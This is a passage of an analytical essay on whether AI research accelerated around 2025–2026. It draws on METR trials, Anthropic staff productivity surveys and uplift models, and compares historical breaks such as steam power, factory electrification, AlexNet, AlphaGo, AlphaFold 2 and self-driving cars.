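The results in TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) fit this explanation. AI made the developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on the tasks where they had expected it to save a lot of time. The tasks they held back for the same reason may well have gained even more. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the true acceleration was probably larger than the raw data suggest and that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

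Developers who turn down paid work to keep using AI clearly value it, though one reason may be that it makes their work more pleasant.

### What programmers noticed in December 2025

While the second trial was under way, some programmers reported a sudden change. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 about going from roughly 80% manual coding in November to 80% agent coding in December. A month later, Karpathy wrote that coding agents had basically started working in December. In early January 2026, the Google engineer Jaana Dogan reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had produced in an hour what Dogan's team had built over the previous year. Dogan later explained that this was a toy version and that the prompt had drawn on the best ideas from the team's earlier attempts.

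METR's time horizon results for the same weeks were mixed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 53 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly below the OpenAI model's 32. The essay *METR time horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By that estimate, December was part of a fast trend that began in 2024.

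Statistical evidence of a more recent break came months later. Jaffe and Sherburn dated a break to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and METR dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October. The programmers may therefore have noticed something real before the analysts did. But people can suddenly change how they work without a sudden change in the models.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work take 30 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the task by hand. With a 45% success rate, delegating takes 63 minutes on average, so it makes sense to do every task by hand. With a 55% success rate, it takes 57 minutes, so it makes sense to delegate them all. The programmer's habits change completely, but the saving is only three minutes per task. So Karpathy's account is strong evidence that agents had become good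 enough for his work, but much weaker evidence that their rate of improvement had changed.

### Anthropic's staff estimates

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees about their uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies their useful output. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% productivity boost. Later estimates were higher:

| When | Models | People asked | Reported uplift |
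|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Earlier Claude models | 132 | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | Geometric mean 4 |
| November 2026 | Internal models | Informal reports | About 12 |

Outsiders were skeptical from the start. In a discussion started by the pseudonymous writer wunan, one participant rejected the November 2025 figures, citing METR's first trial. Todd discounted the April figure because of that trial and because the informal poll was biased toward the people who use AI most.

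The rise from 2 to 4 in two months is also less clear than it looks, because Anthropic asked a much larger group and Todd's figures are a different kind of average. In a small survey, one person's answer can shift the mean a lot. Answers in the 16-person survey ranged from 1.3 to 8, and removing the highest would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.15.

An even bigger problem is that "4 times more productive" can mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt lists some of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI is as useful as a workforce four times the size, or that AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls the last of these serial labor acceleration. It is worth much more than a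 larger workforce, because extra people have to coordinate and often wait for one another.

The speedup on tasks that suit AI can be much larger than the speedup across a whole job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people about time savings on tasks that suit AI. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. If tasks that take a quarter of the time made up half of someone's old workload, and AI didn't help with the rest, the person would finish the same work in 62.5% of the time. They would be 1.6 times faster overall, although they could honestly report being 4 times faster on half the job.

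Workers also report larger gains in speed than in value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. One reason for the gap is that people use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data that might have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

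Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also estimated in hindsight that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, so the sample was far from random.

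Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated time was 1.5 to 13 times the actual time, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on uplift, because the sessions leave out work done without AI and include projects that nobody would have done by hand. In a small sample of one employee's work, such projects accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.

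Insiders don't always overestimate AI capability. Anthropic also used the 16-person survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's design could have made the model look less capable than it was. The lowest answer available was a less than 50% chance within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. The survey's text also stated that its purpose was to help rule a level of capability in or out, and it referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant.

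### What eightfold code output implies

Thomas Kwa tried to estimate uplift at Anthropic without relying on anyone's impressions. In July 2026, Kwa started from the company's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. In the simplest version of Kwa's model,

uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding.

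The uplift barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to thinking and planning, so they have to write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The hours this frees raise their uplift to 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they spend 83% of their time on it, so they only have to write it about five times as fast to produce the same amount, and the uplift is 2.9.

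The quality of the code matters much more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate of this ratio, leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which gives an uplift of 2.1. If half of the remaining output were useless, the uplift would be only about 1.5. Kwa considers such large corrections unlikely and estimates an uplift of about 2.5, but other METR staff disagree.

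*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check because it followed the same employees over time. Their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so a change in who worked at the company can't be the whole explanation. But employees chose when to adopt the tools, and the models were improving at the same time. The paper also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. A rise in output therefore doesn't imply an equal rise in finished research.

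### From faster work to faster progress

Greenblatt's estimate was lower still. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work about 1.55 times as fast, with low confidence. Greenblatt converts uplift into the pace of AI progress much as Cotra does, but gives labor slightly more weight than computing power for experiments. If about a third of progress comes from larger training runs, the formula is

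pace = ⅔ · L^0.55 · C^0.45 + ⅓

where L is the uplift to labor and C is the increase in computing power for experiments, both relative to what they would have been without AI. A pace of 2 means progress twice as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt thinks a labor exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 is somewhat plausible. The table gives the pace when C is 1.

| Estimate of uplift | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
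|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt, April) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa, July) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (staff poll, April) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (staff reports, November) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

On Greenblatt's central assumptions, doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 5.3, so even a fourfold uplift wouldn't quite be enough. In the document released with Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40. Greenblatt found that estimate very hard to believe if staff really meant that AI was as useful as working four times as fast.

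Cotra's figure of roughly 10 for a doubled pace is higher than Greenblatt's 5.3 mainly because it accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. The figure is close to the 12 that staff informally report, but Cotra calls it very uncertain, so the agreement only modestly supports either number.

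A faster pace may also require less uplift than these calculations suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace doubles if labor and computing power for experiments both rise to 2.5 times their expected level. That uplift would match Kwa's estimate and wouldn't need to be close to 10. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, rather than METR's 80%. The argument depends on how much Anthropic actually increased its computing power for experiments, which can't be inferred from the incentive alone.

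### Exaggeration or early warning

There are good reasons to think insiders exaggerate. In METR's trial, experienced professionals got even the direction of the effect wrong. Volunteers for a poll about AI are likely to be enthusiasts, and staff at a company that is about to sell shares have incentives to believe its products are extraordinary. On Greenblatt's central assumptions, a twelvefold uplift would nearly triple the pace of progress, but METR estimated that the pace had only about doubled. Anthropic was more cautious than its staff. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI.

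Mowshowitz thinks outsiders made the larger mistake. People inside the laboratories had been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was speeding up, and METR's assessment then supported them. Insiders had used stronger, unreleased models for months, which gave them information that outsiders couldn't get from public benchmarks. Outsiders kept citing a trial of early 2025 tools to discount reports about much better ones. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the 2026 survey. METR leans toward thinking that knowing about the trial made its staff more accurate, but notes that they may have overreacted to it.

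The numbers are consistent with staff being right that uplift rose but overstating its size. In April, the staff figure of 4 was about 2.6 times Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55. If staff still exaggerated by the same factor in November, their figure of 12 would correspond to a true uplift of about 4.6. That is close to the 4.7 or so that a pace of 1.9 requires on Greenblatt's central assumptions, if AI caused the whole increase.

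A match this close is partly luck, because each of those numbers is very rough. People may also exaggerate more, or less, as they get used to the tools. But a group can overstate its uplift every time and still be right that it is rising. So the change between surveys is more informative than the level, as long as the surveyor asks the same people the same question. Anthropic's published figures don't meet that condition.

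Insiders who judge their own work correctly may still misjudge the field. Anthropic's staff could see the company's models improving faster without knowing whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI or every lab had sped up.

### Combining reports with other evidence

Testimony can shift a judgment without settling it. The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, or odds of 1 to 9. New trend data are six times as likely if progress has accelerated as if it has not, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Then a researcher at a leading company reports that progress has sped up. The analyst gives this report a ratio of 2, which raises the probability to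 about 57%.

| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Trend data | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Trend data and one report | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Trend data and the same report counted three times | 48 to 9 | 84% |

The last row is a mistake. Two colleagues who repeat the researcher's claim because they heard it at lunch add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 57%. A colleague who has used the same model on different problems adds some, but less than a second independent witness would. If we give that colleague's report a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the probability rises to 63%.

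The ratio of 2 also needs a justification. It would be right if 80% of researchers in that position would make such a report during a real acceleration and 40% would make it without one. If people at the company announce a breakthrough with every new model, the ratio is close to 1, and their enthusiasm should hardly change anyone's mind. A similar report from someone who has often been unimpressed by new models deserves a higher ratio.

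It is easy to double count the evidence from November 2026 in the same way. Lorica notes that METR's assessment drew on employee surveys as well as interviews, so staff reports and METR's conclusion partly share a source. Cotra, Mowshowitz and Lorica all relied on that assessment, so their articles are not three more independent findings. Testimony can also overlap with trend data, because employees may be repeating what they saw in their company's internal charts.

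### Surveys that would say more

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. Its questions include how many months someone would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of that person, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gain more objectively than the workers themselves. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a random sample, and would like an outside group to run the survey. A company that publishes a result should at least publish the question and how long respondents spent answering it.

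Larger samples reduce only random error. If individual answers typically differ from the group's average by a factor of 2, a survey of 16 people estimates the geometric mean to within a factor of about 1.4, and a survey of 130 to within about 1.13. If everyone overestimates by 50%, both surveys will still be about 50% too high. For questions about whether a model could replace a researcher, METR recommends neutral wording and either letting respondents enter any percentage or offering an option as low as 1%.

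Surveying the same people again would make their answers easier to check. METR's respondents forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. A repeat survey could compare each person's forecast with their later estimate, although both would be self-reports. Collecting answers before employees discuss them or see the company's internal charts would also make the answers more independent.

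Attaching real consequences to survey answers would encourage people to think harder. In METR's survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests actually taking away some participants' access for a month, which would also give them a recent experience of working without AI to compare with.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how the company allocates its computing power. Such records don't rely on people's memory, but AI could do a large share of the work without producing a large gain in useful results. A company could calibrate its surveys by giving a new internal model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks early. It would ask every team about its progress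 and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams had the model. If the early teams reported a 60% gain and the reviewers found a 20% gain, the company would have evidence of how much to discount the next survey.

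## How past breaks were recognized, missed or wrongly announced

Researchers can't run an experiment to see whether people would recognize an acceleration while it was happening, so they have to rely on history. Past technologies give some idea of how often progress really jumped, how soon informed people noticed, and how often they announced a break that never came.

### Ten large jumps

The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project kept updating until 2020. Its researchers gathered possible examples of abrupt progress from their own knowledge, online searches and a public bounty. They then looked for measures with enough historical data and converted each jump into years of progress. In 38 trends they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 20 were robust. Fourteen of those were worth more than a century of progress.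 Ten events caused them:

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1859 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
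| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

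An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a discontinuity. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that penicillin caused no jump in any of the syphilis trends it examined, and that the printing press's effect is clearer as a faster rate of book production than as a jump. The Great Eastern was a jump in ship size, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years.

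A jump in one measure can have little practical value at first. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. New York held a parade for the cable, but it failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

Some of the jumps were predictable. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. By the time planes had the range to cross the Atlantic, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as ships. The record for crossing the ocean jumped because planes, whose range and speed had both improved fairly smoothly, could now make the trip. Grace thinks someone following rockets could likewise have foreseen the jump of 1957.

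### Why the count is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. That is not the chance of finding one in any technology, because AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and was deliberately looking for jumps. According to a comment on the essay *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a technology first had to attract attention as possibly discontinuous, and then still look promising after some quick research, before anyone collected data. The 32% is therefore the share of strong candidates that turned out to contain such a jump. If the 38 trends were the most promising of 1,000 and none of the others contained a jump, the true share would be 1.2%.

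The disputed jumps in AI also amount to months of progress, and we can infer almost nothing about how often such small jumps happen from how often century-sized ones do.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a jump of ten years or more also had a sharp change of rate, compared with at most one of the 18 without such a jump. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a score far above the trend line is a reason to take a possible change in the rate of progress more seriously.

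But part of this pattern is an artifact of the method. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. One year at the new rate equals 14 years at the old one, so even if only the rate had changed, the first score afterwards would count as a 13-year jump. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

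### Steam and the growth statistics

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Its technical advantage was soon clear because customers could measure how much less coal it used. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that a Watt engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that took 30 pounds in an older engine. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal they saved, so buyer and seller had to agree on the size of the saving.

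Steam's effect on the economy came much later. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1800 and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850, with the first railways, and peaked at 0.38 points from 1850 to 1870. As late as 1830, steam supplied no more power than water wheels, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Cheap high-pressure engines didn't reach the textile mills until the 1840s.

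Even the peak was too small for a break test to detect. If yearly figures vary by 2 points around their trend, detecting a rise of 0.38 points would take more than 200 years of data, by the formula used earlier for productivity data. Crafts instead built the estimate from the cost of steam power and the share of engines and railways in the economy, and says nobody had attempted this for the whole period before.

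Historians also identified a sharp break in British productivity growth that revised estimates later replaced with a modest, later acceleration. In 1981, the leading estimates showed total factor productivity growing 0.2% a year before 1800 and 1.3% a year over the next three decades. The revised figures are 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831 and 0.75% a year over the following four decades.

By these estimates, steam never added as much to yearly growth as information technology did in the United States from 1974 to 1990, when Solow saw no sign of computers in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests the true paradox is that people expected so much from computers so soon.

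### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David made electricity the standard example of a delayed effect. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he pointed out that four decades passed between the first central power stations, in the early 1880s, and the productivity gains that electricity brought to American factories in the 1920s.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. That typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but fuel for power was at most about 3% of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1%. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because a factory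 could then arrange its machines in the order of the work.

Some engineers recognized the benefits of electric drive early. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports that it often raised a factory's output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories at the turn of the century, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

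Crocker's reports correctly described the gains that were possible, but those gains were not typical. If every factory that switched between 1899 and 1909 had gained 25%, the change would have added about half a percentage point to annual growth in manufacturing output per hour. Devine's figures show growth of 1.3% a year in that decade, slightly slower than in the one before. Most factories still used shafts, and the reports that reached engineering meetings probably came from the best plants.

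The break came after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that growth in manufacturing output per hour jumped from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if the cause was general. Electricity was one general change, and the labor market was another. The end of mass immigration from Europe had helped make real industrial wages 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a reason to use labor better and keep their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electricity and these changes in the labor market.

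About 15 years of data would be enough to detect a change that large, even if yearly growth varied by 5 percentage points around its trend. In 1929, a committee led by Herbert Hoover was already describing recent economic developments as an acceleration. Confirmation took four decades, mainly because nobody had compiled long, consistent statistics before John Kendrick's 1961 study of US productivity. In its introduction, Solomon Fabricant wrote that there was "little question" about the change in trend.

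### AlexNet

AI researchers already had a way to measure progress in image recognition before the break of 2012. ImageNet, an annual contest in labeling photographs, began in 2010 with a best error rate of 28.2%, which fell to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, reached 16.4%. At the previous year's pace of 2.4 points, that 9.4-point drop would have taken about four years. It took one, so the discontinuity was about three years.

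The size of the discontinuity depends on the scale used to measure progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which gave discontinuities of four and six years. All three figures are based on a trend with two data points.

Later results look more like a slope break. The error rate had fallen by about 9% in the year before AlexNet. In the three years after AlexNet, it fell by an average of 40% a year. By 2015 it was 3.6%, below the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives for the better of two human labelers. AlexNet's score alone couldn't have established a slope break, but researchers acted on that score anyway. One or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later, according to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution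 Look Like?*. Researchers quickly copied the method because it beat theirs on a test they already accepted.

### AlphaGo

Go is a harder case because its record of past scores was not as good. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports a programmer's warning that the early ratings are poor, since programs rarely played in human tournaments. In early 2014, a program called Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone advantage. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, guessed that a program would need perhaps ten more years to win without one. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, without a handicap in October 2015, and then Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

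AlphaGo's success came about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed. But if Go programs had been gaining one stone a year, they would have caught up with the best human players in 2018, which would make AlphaGo only two years early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argues that AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go.

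Computing power accounts for much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating was about 2,180 with one graphics processor and 3,140 with 176, while the earlier program Crazy Stone's was about 1,930. AlphaGo's lead was about 250 points on modest hardware and 1,200 on the hardware DeepMind used for matches. Computer Go probably did jump ahead by a few years' worth of progress, but a large part of the jump came from a company spending far more than hobbyists and small teams could. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found very regular progress in computer chess. The one visible jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the testers moved to faster machines.

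Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo easily, although DeepMind had published the program's October games against Fan Hui in January. AlphaGo had improved since those games, so they were out of date. Lee lost four games of five, five months after the Fan Hui match, and after that confirmation hardly anyone disputed that programs could beat the best players.

### AlphaFold 2

Experts confirmed AlphaFold 2's advance even faster. The system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives researchers the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and independent assessors score the predictions. The score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the structure that is right.

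DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2018), who works on the same problem, calculated that the first AlphaFold had made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in one two-year round. He noted that university groups had made an equally large gain in the previous round and got few headlines for it.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4. AlQuraishi (2020) wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that scores above 90 for most proteins had seemed likely only in the late 2020s, and described never having expected to see science advance so rapidly. The jump was smaller when measured against the trend. In 2018 AlQuraishi had extended the latest trend for the hardest proteins, including the first AlphaFold, and found that it would reach about 85 in 2022. The best models in 2020 averaged about 85 on the most difficult targets,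 according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). They therefore made four years of projected progress in two, a discontinuity of about two years.

The two estimates differ partly because the scale has a ceiling. Laboratory errors make it hard for even a perfect prediction to score much above 90, so each of the last few points represents more progress than a point lower on the scale. AlQuraishi's ten-year forecast was about those last points, while a straight-line projection gives them the same weight as any others.

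The organizers announced at the conference that they considered the problem solved for single proteins. They could be confident so soon because the contest was blind, the assessors were independent, and they had checked that the proteins weren't unusually easy that year. They also noted that AlphaFold 2 rivaled laboratory accuracy on only about two thirds of the targets, and that the field had made little progress on complexes of several proteins. The contest didn't measure the value to medicine, where a new drug typically takes a decade or more to develop.

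### Announced breaks that failed or came late

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The physics behind this optimism was a real discontinuity. But even for explosives, AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons brought a clear gain only in energy per weight, not in cost-effectiveness. Cheap fuel doesn't make electricity cheap, because customers also pay for power stations and wires. If fuel were 30% of a bill, free fuel would cut the bill by only 30%.

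Three years before the speech, General Electric's research director, C. G. Suits, had already called atomic power an exceptionally costly way to obtain energy. The first large US plant opened in 1957, and construction costs rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the late 1970s. The technology succeeded, eventually supplying about a fifth of US electricity, but the prediction about its price was wrong.

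The break in self-driving cars came later than forecast. In 2004 no vehicle finished a desert race organized by the US military's research agency, and a year later five did. Forecasts became bold after Google began testing cars on public roads. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

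Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. By 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities, still a tiny share of American travel. People who expected driverless cars by 2020 were right that the technology could work, but they underestimated how long it would take to work nearly everywhere.

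A successful demonstration couldn't have settled the question, because serious accidents are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organization RAND, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, it would have to drive

miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. AlexNet needed only a set of photographs.

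### Adoption curves and their ceilings

Forecasters often try to predict a technology's spread by fitting a curve to its first few years. The usual choice is the logistic function, here with K as the ceiling, r as the early growth rate and t₀ as the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling:

share of adopters = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − t₀)))

As with the S-curves fitted to METR's time horizons, early data can't determine the ceiling. Long before the midpoint t₀, the curve is almost exactly the exponential K·e^(r·(t − t₀)), so a higher ceiling K with a later midpoint can give almost the same numbers. The three technologies in the table all start at 1% of households and reach 6.9% after five years.

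| Year | Ceiling 15% | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 14% | 22% | 36% |
| 15 | 15% | 29% | 80% |

Through year 5 the columns never differ by more than 0.4 points, which is less than the error of most surveys. By year 15 one technology is in 15% of homes and another is in 80%.

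The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model in 1969 that explains the S-shape. Some people adopt a product on their own, and others copy those who already have it:

new adopters this year = (p + q·N/K) × (K − N)

Even a more detailed model of adoption can't show from early data where adoption will level off. In a model where p is the strength of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation, p = 0.01, q = 0.40 and a ceiling of 100% give 4.3% adoption after three years. With p = 0.04, q = 0.44 and a ceiling of 25%, adoption is 4.2%. After ten years, it is 47% in the first case and 23% in the second.

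Bass is remembered for correctly forecasting roughly when color television sales would peak in the United States. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that analysts who fit the Bass model to early data tend to put the ceiling too low, close to the number of people who have already adopted the product, and then raise it as sales grow. Early on, analysts can estimate the ceiling better by asking who could use the product and what it would cost them than by studying the shape of the curve.

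### Tests of the hype cycle

The technology research firm Gartner describes a different pattern in its "hype cycle", which the analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. Expectations rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover as people learn what the technology is good for. If most technologies followed this pattern, disappointment would usually be followed by success.

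Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations peak, fall into a trough and then recover. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany compared Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved through the stages in roughly the expected order. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

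A technology can disappear from Gartner's hype cycle chart without having failed. Gartner dropped "big data" in 2015 because it had become commonplace. But analysts who look only at technologies that reached the end of the cycle will find that nearly all of them recovered from disappointment, because the ones that didn't recover are missing. By The Economist's figures, technologies recover from a slump in enthusiasm about 40% of the time. Such a slump is weak evidence about whether the technology itself has stopped improving.

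### Comparing the cases

| Case | When the change came | What informed people said | What showed it first | Time to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Engine in 1769, peak effect on growth in 1850–1870 | Buyers paid for measured savings | Coal use | A few years for the engine, over two centuries for the effect on growth |
| Electric factories | Motors from 1883, productivity from 1919 | Engineers reported large gains by 1901 | Output of single plants | Ten years for early reports, four decades for full statistics |
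| AlexNet | 2012 | Most rivals adopted the method within a year | ImageNet error rate | About a year |
| AlphaGo | 2015–2016 | A leading programmer had expected ten more years in 2014 | Matches with professionals | Five months |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | A specialist had expected it in the late 2020s | Blind contest scores | Days |
| Nuclear power too cheap to meter | Never | Officials promised it, some engineers doubted it | Construction costs | About two decades to refute |
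| Self-driving cars by 2020 | A limited service in 2020 | Companies promised 2017 to 2021 | Rides without a driver | The date itself |

When experts already had a test they trusted, they recognized a new ability within a year. They were much worse at predicting one. Coulom and AlQuraishi, both experts in their fields, expected the advances there to come many years later than they did. No single contest could confirm the 2024 acceleration in AI, and researchers took about a year even to suspect it. Economic effects took decades to confirm, either because they were small, as with steam, or because nobody had compiled the figures.

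These cases make early recognition look more reliable than it is, because people remember correct announcements better than mistaken ones. Suppose experts announce 20 breaks, of which 5 are real. If later writers remember all 5 real ones but only 3 of the 15 mistakes, the experts will seem to have been right 63% of the time instead of 25%. The list also leaves out any breaks that nobody has noticed yet. A fairer estimate would require collecting every announcement from some past year, regardless of outcome, and checking how many were right.
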